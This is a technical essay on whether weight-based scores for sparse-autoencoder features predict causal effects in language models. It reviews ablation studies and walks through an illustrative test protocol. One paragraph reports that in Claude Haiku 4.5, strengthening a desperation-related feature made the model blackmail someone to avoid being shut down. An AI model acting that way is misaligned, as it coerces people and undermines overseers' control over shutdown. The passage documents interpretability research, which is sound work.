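Testing one feature at a time would find nothing, because each cosine has a z-score of about 1. But the combined contribution is easy to detect. If the 300 decoder directions are roughly perpendicular to one another, their sum has a cosine of 0.02 × √300 ≈ 0.35 with the neuron, a z-score of over 16. The summed contribution of features that are active together is therefore worth scoring, as well as each feature separately.

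The same arithmetic applies when many neurons read a single feature. Suppose a feature raises the input of 500 active neurons by 0.1 each, and each neuron adds 0.05 to the same logit per unit of activation. Since these contributions all have the same sign, removing the feature lowers the logit by 2.5. A single neuron with a cosine of 0.5 and the same output weight would contribute only 0.125. Path patching the 500 connections one at a time would show a negligible effect for each.

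One way to find out how much weak connections matter is to remove them during training. In *Circuit Tracing*, even a short prompt could produce millions of links between features, which Ameisen and colleagues pruned afterwards. The experiment in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* instead pruned connections during training, using the small model Pythia-70M and dictionaries of 4,096 features. It multiplied each virtual weight by a learned mask of 0 or 1 and penalised masks of 1, so two features were connected either on every input or on none. Attention patterns and normalisation scales still came from the original model.

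The fewer connections the features kept, the worse they reconstructed the model's activations. This suggests the weak connections matter collectively, but the experiment can't show how much. Even with every connection in place, reconstruction was worse than with ordinary dictionaries, because the masked version leaves out reconstruction errors, which build up from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating during training.

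In the run with about 100 connections per feature, a feature that responds to capitalised words after "of" kept 169 incoming connections. Most came from features that respond to "of" in different contexts. A dictionary can therefore produce a long list of weak connections by splitting one direction into many, even if the model uses a single direction. The experimenter doubted that these connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs, and expected obvious gains only with fewer than 20 connections per feature.

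*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a looser constraint. It trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the derivatives between their features. This shrinks the weak connections without removing them, and the strong ones can differ from token to token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the language model itself sparse, with only about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. Such a model may be easier to understand, but studying it can't show how an ordinary model uses its weak connections.

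### A small cosine with a large activation

A large activation can make up for a small cosine. In the earlier example, a feature with a cosine of 0.2 and an activation of 30 contributed five times as much to a neuron's input as one with a cosine of 0.6 and an activation of 2.

Activations need care in such comparisons because their size depends partly on the length of the stream vector. An SAE's encoder takes a dot product with this vector, so a longer vector gives a larger activation at the same angle. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that standard SAE features can respond to a token's overall size instead of its content. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the stream vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other tokens.

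Normalisation cancels differences in the length of the residual stream, so an activation of 400 in a stream of length 1,000 contributes no more than an activation of 40 in a stream of length 100. To compare features at different tokens, we should divide each activation by the length of the stream at that token.

### Changing the size of the whole stream

Normalisation also lets a feature affect later components that don't respond to its direction. Suppose a feature is as long as the rest of the stream and perpendicular to it. The stream is then √2 times as long as it would be without the feature, so normalisation shrinks everything else by 29%. Leading logits that would have been 4, 2 and 1 become about 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the probability of the first, counting only those three tokens, falls from 0.84 to 0.73.

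Attention heads respond in the same way. If the feature is at the position that attends, it shrinks all the head's scores by the same factor and flattens the attention pattern. If it is at a position the head attends to, it shrinks only that position's score. (Biases complicate this slightly, because the model adds them after normalisation.)

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) provides the clearest demonstration. It examines neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Earlier researchers named them entropy neurons because changing their activations changes the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

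Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on 25,600 tokens and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated the test with the final normalisation's denominator frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. These six neurons therefore act mostly by changing the size of the residual stream.

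The unembedding of GPT-2 Small takes a 768-dimensional residual stream as input, but about a dozen of those dimensions barely affect its output. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions, so the cosine between a neuron's output weights and any token's unembedding vector would be close to zero. The neurons can instead be identified by the share of their output weights that lies in these dimensions. Those with the largest shares also had the largest effects through normalisation, both in GPT-2 Small and in Llama 2 7B.

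The effect can be large on repeated text, where the model is usually very confident. When the researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average during the repeat, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, since it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its activation also fell when the researchers disabled an attention head in layer 5 that helps the model continue repeated text. That head therefore influences the model's confidence by changing the neuron's activation, which in turn changes the size of the stream.

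Baroni and colleagues later tested the explanation by removing normalisation from GPT-2, replacing the denominators with constants one at a time while fine-tuning the model. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Fine-tuning alone weakened these neurons too, so removing normalisation may not account for the whole change. The altered model was also more confident, as expected if it had lost a mechanism for lowering confidence.

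Changes in the stream's size matter for ordinary components too. Baroni and colleagues measured each GPT-2 Small attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and compared it with an estimate that froze the final denominator. The average error was 49% of the average effect. Stolfo and colleagues found no such gap for random neurons, but they measured the loss instead of a logit, and a whole head can write a much larger vector than one neuron. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the denominators, so they leave out any influence a feature has through the stream's size.

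*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, ablating entropy neurons changes whether a model relies on its context or on what it learned in training. If so, these neurons must do more than rescale the logits, because multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change the top answer.

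None of these experiments used SAE features, but the arithmetic is the same for any vector in the residual stream. A feature whose decoder direction lies in the ignored dimensions could therefore act the same way.

### How much a low score rules out

A low cosine, together with recorded activations, limits the direct effect. Suppose a feature has a decoder of length one and a cosine of 0.02 with a neuron whose folded input weights have length 5. If the feature's activation never exceeds 30 and the stream's size is never below 10 where the feature is active, its direct contribution is at most 30 × 5 × 0.02 / 10 = 0.3. If the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, and its input on those tokens is always below −0.3, removing this contribution can't switch the neuron on. The limit assumes that the stream's size stays fixed, and it excludes the feature's effects through other components.

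## How well do weight scores predict causal effects?

Researchers can test whether a weight score predicts causal effects by computing the score first, then intervening on the features and checking whether high-scoring ones have larger effects. Few have done this for SAE features. In the most direct test, high-scoring features changed the component they aligned with much more than low-scoring features did. The evidence that weight scores predict changes in the model's answers is much weaker, and most of it concerns whole attention heads or scores that also use activations.

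### Attention in the next layer

Liu and Deng used weights alone to flag features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B as query specialists or key hubs. At each of eight to ten layers per model, they sampled 100 flagged features and took the text on which each was most active. They removed each feature at the token where its activation peaked, then measured attention in the next-layer head where the feature had its highest score.

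Each flagged feature had a comparison feature that failed both criteria in every head. It also had to be active at the same token and have a decoder length within 5% of the flagged feature's. For query specialists, Liu and Deng measured the KL divergence between the attention patterns with and without the feature. For key hubs, they averaged the attention that later tokens paid to the feature's position and measured how much this average changed. The ranges below cover all the layers tested:

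| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | KL divergence (nats) | Change in average attention received |
| Median for flagged features | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median for comparison features | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs where the flagged feature had the larger effect | 93–100% | 88–98% |

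The ratios are large partly because their denominators are close to zero. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, a KL divergence of 0.010 corresponds to a shift to 57% and 43%, and 0.246 to a shift to 81% and 19%. At 0.00004, the attention moves by half a percentage point. The key-hub effects look tiny because they are averages over about 50 to 80 later tokens. An average fall of 0.001 across 60 tokens could mean that one token attended to the hub six percentage points less.

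A more serious problem is that Liu and Deng matched the features' decoder lengths but describe no matching on activation. Each flagged feature was at its peak activation, while its comparison feature only had to be active. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two features align equally well with a head but one is ten times as active, removing it causes about 100 times the KL divergence, which is a typical ratio in the query test. Taking square roots turns the range of 43 to 2,161 into about 7 to 46, close to the range for key hubs, where the measured quantity grows in proportion to the change.

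Activation can account for much of the variation in ablation effects. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 feature ablations in Pythia-410M. Activation magnitude alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence in the model's output. The correlation was 0.997 for the forecast

$$\tfrac12\, z_i^2\; d_i^\top G\, d_i$$

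where $G$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction of the stream in that context. Because $G$ depends on the text, a weight score can at best approximate the factor $d_i^\top G\, d_i$, and it leaves out $z_i$.

Alignment must still explain part of Liu and Deng's result, because a query specialist's query strongly favours some keys over others by definition. Comparing pairs with equal activations would show how much it explains. The choice of head also favours the flagged features, since the researchers tested each flagged feature and its comparison feature in the flagged feature's best head.

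Query specialists are fairly rare in Llama, and key hubs make up under 1% of its features, so the Llama test provides little evidence about whether the score can rank more ordinary features. This limitation matters less for query specialists in Gemma, where more than half of all features qualify.

The criteria simulate attention over the whole dictionary, so the ten keys that a query specialist favours may not occur in the test text. Liu and Deng measured how much the head's attention changed, but not whether it moved away from the favoured keys. Their results are therefore better evidence that a feature affects a head than of what it makes the head attend to. The main figures for key hubs are absolute changes, so a hub whose removal raised attention would also count as a success.

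These are probably the easiest causal effects for a weight score to predict, because they are all local and no intermediate component can cancel the signal before it reaches the next layer's attention.

### The logit of a predicted token

Liu and Deng also tested how well the logit lens predicts a feature's effect on the output. They applied it to each feature and flagged those whose ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and whose scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B and a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B met these criteria. They then removed 100 of these features at each of eight layers per model, again on the texts where the features were most active, and recorded the logit of each feature's highest-scoring token.

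The median change in that logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for the flagged features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Comparison features were harder to find here than in the attention test, and only 51 of the 100 flagged features had one in the last Llama layer tested.

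The choice of token favours the flagged features, because nobody predicted that the comparison feature would affect that token. So the researchers also measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, which does not have this bias. The median was 0.016 to 0.38 nats for flagged features and 0.0001 to 0.005 nats for comparison features. The mismatch in activation could still explain some of this difference.

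Even at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median logit change was 1.4. In the Query Lens experiments, the direct path from an early layer predicted almost none of the effects of steering, but that test was harder because it required identifying 25 tokens out of the whole vocabulary. Liu and Deng tested only whether one token's logit would change, in either direction, and only for features with coherent token lists. A weight score can predict that change without accounting well for everything the feature does to the output.

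A change in a logit may not change the model's answer either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token, drawn from 3.9 million features across six models. Removing them significantly lowered the token's logit in 178 of 208 conditions. But 96–98% of the time, the token's rank among all tokens recovered to within twice its original value. The results also differed between SAE families, even on the same base model, and the activation function did not explain the difference. How well a score predicts an effect may therefore depend on how researchers trained the SAE.

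### Which feature changes the answer?

Anthropic tested whether a feature's downstream connections help predict changes in the model's answer. Two features activated on similar texts and promoted tokens related to green, and both were active when the model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

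The two features had very different connections when ranked by TWERA, the virtual weight adjusted for co-activation. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, so the researchers tested it by asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The connections had helped the researchers predict when an apparently inactive feature would affect the answer.

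The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one, giving it different information each time. They scored the position of the right feature as

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

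so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. The results were:

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and TWERA-ranked downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.457 means an average position of 2.4 and 0.355 an average of 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. This is a modest improvement, as Anthropic acknowledges. The test also used only ten groups, and although the researchers repeated each ranking with the candidates in different orders, this didn't add new features to predict. If the ranking of a group stayed the same each time, random guessing over ten groups would have a standard error of about 0.12, so even the best result is only slightly more than one standard error below 0.5. The differences between conditions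 may be more reliable than this standard error suggests because the conditions used the same groups, but Anthropic gives no confidence intervals.

The experiment also can't show how much the weights contributed, because none of the four conditions used virtual weights alone or co-activation alone. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, not SAEs. Every group contained exactly one right answer, so Claude never had to judge whether a feature would have any effect.

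Anthropic applied the same method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, it usually recognised the test and refused. Strengthening one of the candidate features made it blackmail, and the others had no effect. Only that feature had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation instead of merely discussing it. The result is striking, but it is a single case and involved strengthening the feature. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

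### Predictions for a broad sample of features

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested scores on a broader range of features. Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models, excluding those that were almost always or almost never active. The intervention added one copy of a feature's decoder direction to the stream at the last token. The coefficient was the same for every feature, so differences in natural activation could not inflate the results, although longer decoder vectors still changed the stream more.

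Duan measured two things. Stability is how consistently the change in the logits points in the same direction across different contexts. Spread is how many features in a later layer's SAE change their activation by more than 0.05. Duan then tried to predict both from the geometry of the SAE's weights, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours'. A larger set of predictors added activation frequency, co-activation and the feature's direct effect on the logits, but left out activation magnitude. These are the rank correlations on features held out from fitting:

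| Model | Stability: geometry | Stability: larger set | Spread: geometry | Spread: larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

These correlations are useful but much too weak to predict what a particular feature will do. The best single predictor in each model had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.47, which accounts for at most 22% of the variation in ranks. That predictor was the crowding of decoder directions in GPT-2 small, the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits in Llama, and the length of the encoder vector in Gemma, so a rule that works in one model may fail in another.

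Some of the correlation with spread may arise because an intervention with a larger effect can move more later features past a fixed threshold. In Llama, decoder length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the intervention's effect, as expected when every feature has the same coefficient. For stability, the predictions still worked in every model except Gemma after Duan adjusted for effect size and natural activation.

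Duan also used the predictions to choose features and then steered with them in new contexts. In GPT-2 small, the 32 features predicted to steer cleanly had an average stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the 32 predicted to steer badly. In Llama, the two groups hardly differed in stability, but the features predicted to steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect. In Gemma, this difference was only 4%.

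The predictions are about how tidy a feature's effects are. Most geometric scores compare a feature with others in its dictionary, so the results provide little evidence about whether a feature's alignment with a particular head or neuron predicts an effect through that head or neuron.

### Features whose effects depend on the context

A weight score for the output multiplies a fixed decoder direction by a fixed unembedding, so it can only predict an effect that is the same in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how often real effects are that consistent. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the directions of the resulting logit changes. In three kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, few features changed the logits in a consistent direction.

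The researchers distinguish value-like features, which carry stable information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the context contains. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and repeat the word that came next. A feature that supports this copying should promote different words in different texts. Pointer-like features mostly had diffuse effects. The effects of value-like features were more regular but usually spanned several directions instead of one.

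Diffuse effects can still matter for behaviour. In a task that assigned labels to sets of trigger words, Hoang and colleagues found nine features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts. Removing all nine at the last token reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. In 20 control runs, they removed nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. Across four tasks and three kinds of SAE, the loss of accuracy ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points and always exceeded the average loss in the controls. Each test removed the features together, so the results don't show that each one was necessary.

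Hoang and colleagues didn't compute weight scores for these features' readers, so their result doesn't test structural connections. A copying feature might have a strong and consistent connection to one head's query map. A weight score could then correctly predict the feature's effect on the head's attention, but no weight score could predict a fixed effect on the logits, because the head would copy a different word in each text. For features like these, it is better to predict the local effect.

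Predictions from activations can miss effects too, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, a probe that reads features at the last token predicted zero or nearly zero change for 29–37% of the ablations that had a real effect, almost always because the feature was active only at earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of effects missed this way was 4%.

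### Groups of attention heads

Wang tested the coupling coefficient on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm divided the graph of connections that Wang selected between heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and recorded how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, with the same number from each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The result held in six models, although in the larger ones the community could include more than half of a layer's heads.

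The comparison with random sets overstates the value of the weight-based map. Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the improvement, and researchers can identify those heads from their behaviour without a map. The map added the other 25 heads, and removing them as well raised the share destroyed to 94.7%. A better control would remove the five induction heads along with 25 random heads, to show how much of that increase any 25 heads could cause. Wang also chose this community because its function was already known and did not ablate the other four communities, so the experiment doesn't test whether communities found from weights generally have a function.

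One result comes closer to testing individual connections. A head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token had the strongest key-side coupling with each of the five induction heads. Induction depends on such a connection, so ranking by weight score correctly found a known part of the circuit. But Wang didn't measure the effect of cutting only that connection.

Wang deleted two stream directions in six models, which destroyed 82–96% of copying, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. In the three Pythia models, the deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats. That leaves a model about as bad as guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, so it can't copy either. Wang also had to estimate the positional directions for Pythia from activations, so the choice of directions didn't depend on weights alone.

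In GPT-2 small, deleting Wang's two directions removed 92% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. Deleting the top two principal directions of the activations removed 87% of copying and raised the loss by 7.0 nats. In the medium and large models, deleting the principal directions removed slightly more copying than deleting Wang's directions, but again did much more damage to ordinary text. All these tests were on attention heads or residual-stream directions, not SAE features.

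### A group that beat its null model but failed ablation

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, warns against treating a statistically unusual pattern as a causal one. Xu grouped heads by co-activation, meaning that they focused sharply on the same texts, then set a chosen group's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups.

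The groups passed in two ordinary models. Removing ten heads from OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy on natural text from 28% to 10%. Removing nine from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy from 28% to 21% and lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0. The loss rose by only 0.05 nats, so a researcher who measured only the loss could easily have missed this effect. Xu also counts two tests on artificial repeated sequences as passes, but OLMo's accuracy on these sequences was 1% before any ablation, so removing heads could hardly lower it.

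OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Xu found no group structure in it on natural text until separating the texts by which subnetworks they used. In one set of texts, the groups then matched known types of head 3.05 standard deviations better than in random divisions of the texts. Removing the most isolated group, which had 22 heads, lowered the model's loss on those texts by 0.65 nats, compared with 0.08 for random groups. Removing the same group lowered the loss on the other texts by 1.25 nats.

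Xu concludes that the group is not a circuit for those texts. The heads clearly had a causal effect, but removing them improved the model's predictions on average. The evidence is slightly more mixed than Xu suggests, because on the texts where Xu found the group, ablation also lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria. Xu also used the null model to test the groups in that set of texts as a whole, not to test whether these 22 heads were unusual.

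The failure of Xu's method is at most indirect evidence against weight scores, because the method uses activations. But it shows that a candidate can come from a pattern well above chance and still have the opposite effect from the one predicted. Xu found another mismatch early in Pythia's training, when heads already attended strongly to the previous token but removing them didn't harm the model's predictions.

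### Local effects, logits and behaviour

The studies used different scores to predict different things, so their success rates are not comparable:

| Study | Basis of the score | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Deng, attention | SAE and model weights | Local: next-layer attention | Larger than comparison feature in 88–100% of pairs |
| Liu and Deng, tokens | SAE and model weights | Logit of one token | Larger than comparison feature in 88–100% of pairs |
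| Duan, geometry only | SAE weights | Stability of logit changes; spread to later features | Rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Anthropic | Transcoder and model weights, co-activation, text descriptions | Behaviour: a changed answer | Normalised rank of 0.355, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Wang, head community | Model weights, with the community chosen by known function | Behaviour: copying | 94.7% lost, against 1.9% for random heads |
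| Xu | Co-activation of heads | Behaviour: next-token prediction | Passed in two ordinary models, failed in OLMoE |

None of these studies used an SAE feature's alignment with a particular head or neuron to predict how the feature changes the model's behaviour through that component. Liu and Deng came closest, but they measured effects only on the head's attention pattern. Extending their test would mean removing the same features from the same heads' queries or keys, recording the model's answers, and repeating this with comparison features matched on activation.

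## How would the whole test be run on one feature?

A test that follows one feature from its weights to the model's answer needs about 150 prompts and no training. The feature, head and results in the example below are invented, and every number without a named source is illustrative.

The model has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions and heads of width 256, like Gemma 2 2B. The SAE is at the end of layer 12 and the reader is head 5 in layer 13, so only normalisation lies between them. The feature is active at the end of unfinished sentences whose next word should be a month, such as "Mara sent the report in June. The month in which she sent it was". The hypothesis is that the feature makes head 5 attend to month names, which helps the model answer "June". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which a handful of feature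 pairs explained how strongly one of GPT-2's Name Mover heads attends to a name.

### Fixing the prediction first

The researcher finds the feature, labels it and picks the head using one set of texts, the discovery set. The test then uses new prompts, because a feature and a head that someone chose for looking connected on some texts will usually look less connected on others. Before running the new prompts, the researcher writes down:

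- the reader, which is head 5's query map at the last token
- the local prediction, that removing the feature will lower head 5's attention to the month name
- the behavioural prediction, that removing it will lower the logit of the right month minus the average logit of the other eleven
- the smallest change in this logit difference worth detecting, here 0.2
- which prompts count, here those where the feature is active at the last token and the model's top answer is right before any intervention

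The direction of the effect matters as much as its size. When Xu removed a group of heads from OLMoE, the loss changed a great deal, but in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, say a test must also specify a quantity of interest, a reference distribution, a null hypothesis, a statistic, and a rule for rejecting the null. Here the quantity is the change in the logit difference, and the reference distribution comes from removing matched control features. The null hypothesis is that removing the feature and removing the controls change the logit difference equally on average. The statistic is the average difference between the two changes, and the researcher rejects the null if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

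### Scoring the alignment

The researcher folds the normalisation gains into the head's weights and computes $C_Q$, the coupling coefficient for the query side, which comes to 0.052. Among 10,000 random vectors, the median score is 0.021 and the highest is 0.034, so the p-value is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. (If the researcher had picked head 5 for having the highest score of the eight heads in its layer, each random vector would also need its best score out of eight.)

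The stricter comparison uses 400 features from the same SAE with similar firing rates, activations and decoder lengths. Of these, 87 score at least 0.052 with head 5. This gives a p-value of 88/401, or 0.22, and puts the feature at the 78th percentile. Head 5 responds to this feature more than to a random direction, but about a fifth of comparable features align with the head at least as well, so the weights alone don't distinguish this feature from them. The test still continues, because a head can use many features.

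The researcher computes pair scores to predict which tokens the head will favour, including the rotary rotation at the distances that occur in the discovery texts. The feature's pair score with a month-name feature is 0.23 higher than its typical score with the features at competing tokens. The two features' normalised activations are about 1.5 and 2.0, so the feature should raise the month's attention score by roughly 0.23 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 0.69 relative to other tokens. If the month receives 0.46 of the head's attention, removing the feature should lower that share to about 0.30.

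### How many prompts?

Test prompts should vary in wording as well as in names and months. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small used on each of 1,000 prompts about singular and plural verbs. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A test with a single template could therefore miss a connection or overstate how widely the model uses one.

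On each prompt, the researcher measures the effect of removing the feature and the effect of removing control features, and subtracts one from the other. This pairing cancels much of the variation between prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent items that a paired comparison needs. When we read logits directly instead of sampling answers, it reduces to

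$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the squared bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. In a pilot on the discovery set, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, so an effect of 0.2 takes 7.85 × 0.64 / 0.04 ≈ 126 prompts. An effect of 0.4 would take only 32, and an effect of 0.1 would take 503. The researcher writes 160 prompts, of which 144 meet the criteria.

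Each of the 144 prompts has its own wording, so we can treat them as independent. Twelve prompts from each of twelve templates would contain less information. If $\rho$ is the correlation between paired differences from the same template, and each template supplies $m$ prompts, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho$ = 0.2 the factor is 3.2, so the 144 prompts give as much information as 45 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors of 2.4 to 12.4 for an experiment with 13 repetitions of each task, and notes that adding tasks, but not repetitions, would have raised the experiment's power.

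### Cutting one connection

For each prompt, the researcher uses path patching to remove the feature from head 5's query alone, at the last token. The researcher then does the same with five control features, one at a time, and averages their effects. Each control is active at the same token and makes a contribution of similar length.

The controls shouldn't be near-duplicates of the feature, because a control that has the same effect would hide the feature's effect. Wang's experiment on Pythia-2.8B had this problem. The group of 443 heads was so large that the layer-matched control set shared 222 heads with it, and removing the control set eliminated 90.5% of copying.

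*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends varying the intervention, so the researcher runs a mean ablation as well as setting the feature to zero. The mean ablation replaces the feature's activation with its average activation at the end of sentences that call for a place. That average is about a quarter of the original activation, so the mean ablation removes about three quarters of it.

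| Change measured (illustrative) | Feature | Controls | Paired difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the month, zero ablation | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Logit difference, zero ablation | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.13 |
| Logit difference, mean ablation | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |

For the middle row, the 144 paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.78, so their average has a standard error of 0.78/√144 = 0.065, and the interval is −0.26 ± 1.96 × 0.065. With twelve templates and a correlation of 0.2 within each template, the standard error would be 1.8 times as large and the interval would run from −0.49 to −0.03. That interval should be a little wider, because 1.96 is too small a factor for only twelve independent units.

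Attention to the month falls by 0.12 instead of the predicted 0.16. This could happen if the feature is less active on the new prompts than on the texts the researcher used to find it. Mean ablation has about three quarters of the effect of zero ablation, as expected if the effect is proportional to the activation.

A paired difference of −0.26 means that the right month's odds against a typical other month fall by about 23%. The connection therefore contributes to the answer but rarely determines it, since the model still gives the right month on 141 of the 144 prompts with the feature removed.

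Logits are a better unit for reporting the effect than standard deviations from the controls, because the number of standard deviations depends heavily on how much the controls happen to vary. In one of Xu's tests, where the five control sets had a standard deviation of 0.04 nats, removing a group of heads raised the loss by 1.44 nats, 36 standard deviations above the average control. In another, where the standard deviation was 0.69 nats, the loss rose by 1.85 nats, only 1.8 standard deviations above the average control.

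### Checking that the test can succeed and fail

If the test finds no effect, the cause could be a mistake in the code. A positive control checks for this by running the same procedure on a connection that is known to exist. Induction heads are a good choice because they depend on an earlier head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that an attention score depends only on what the residual stream contains at the two positions. The score therefore can't depend on which token came before the attended one unless an earlier head has written that information at the attended position.

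In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two previous-token heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, that affect the answer through the induction heads' keys. They also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries but found no significant effect. The same induction heads can thus provide a positive control through their keys and a negative control through their queries. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a similar connection between features. A query-side feature for the token "Web" matches a key-side feature indicating that the previous token was "Web", and together they direct an induction head's attention.

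For Gemma 2 2B, head 0 in layer 15 is a sensible reader for the positive control. Its induction score of 0.94 is the highest of the model's 208 heads, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Nobody has published a catalogue of Gemma's circuits, so the researcher would first have to establish which features this head reads.

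The positive control should be judged mainly by the head's attention, because the model may still copy through other heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three previous-token heads in a small model, each of which was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. Across the models Wang tested, removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition.

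The model also has to be good at the control task. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on repeated sequences to zero, but it had started at only 4%.

The month feature needs a negative control too. The researcher removes it from the query of head 2 in the same layer, where its $C_Q$ is 0.020, about the chance level. The logit difference changes by −0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.02. As a broader check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole procedure on randomised versions of the model and counting how often the result is at least as strong. The p-value formula is the same as for random vectors, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 randomised models.

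### What each outcome permits

An effect counts as absent only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. An interval from −0.6 to 0.3 includes zero, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent, because it also includes effects three times the size the researcher wanted to detect. Some of the tests that Shi and colleagues designed have the same weakness. In one, the null hypothesis is that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and the circuit passes unless the test rejects this hypothesis. Using fewer prompts therefore makes it easier to pass.

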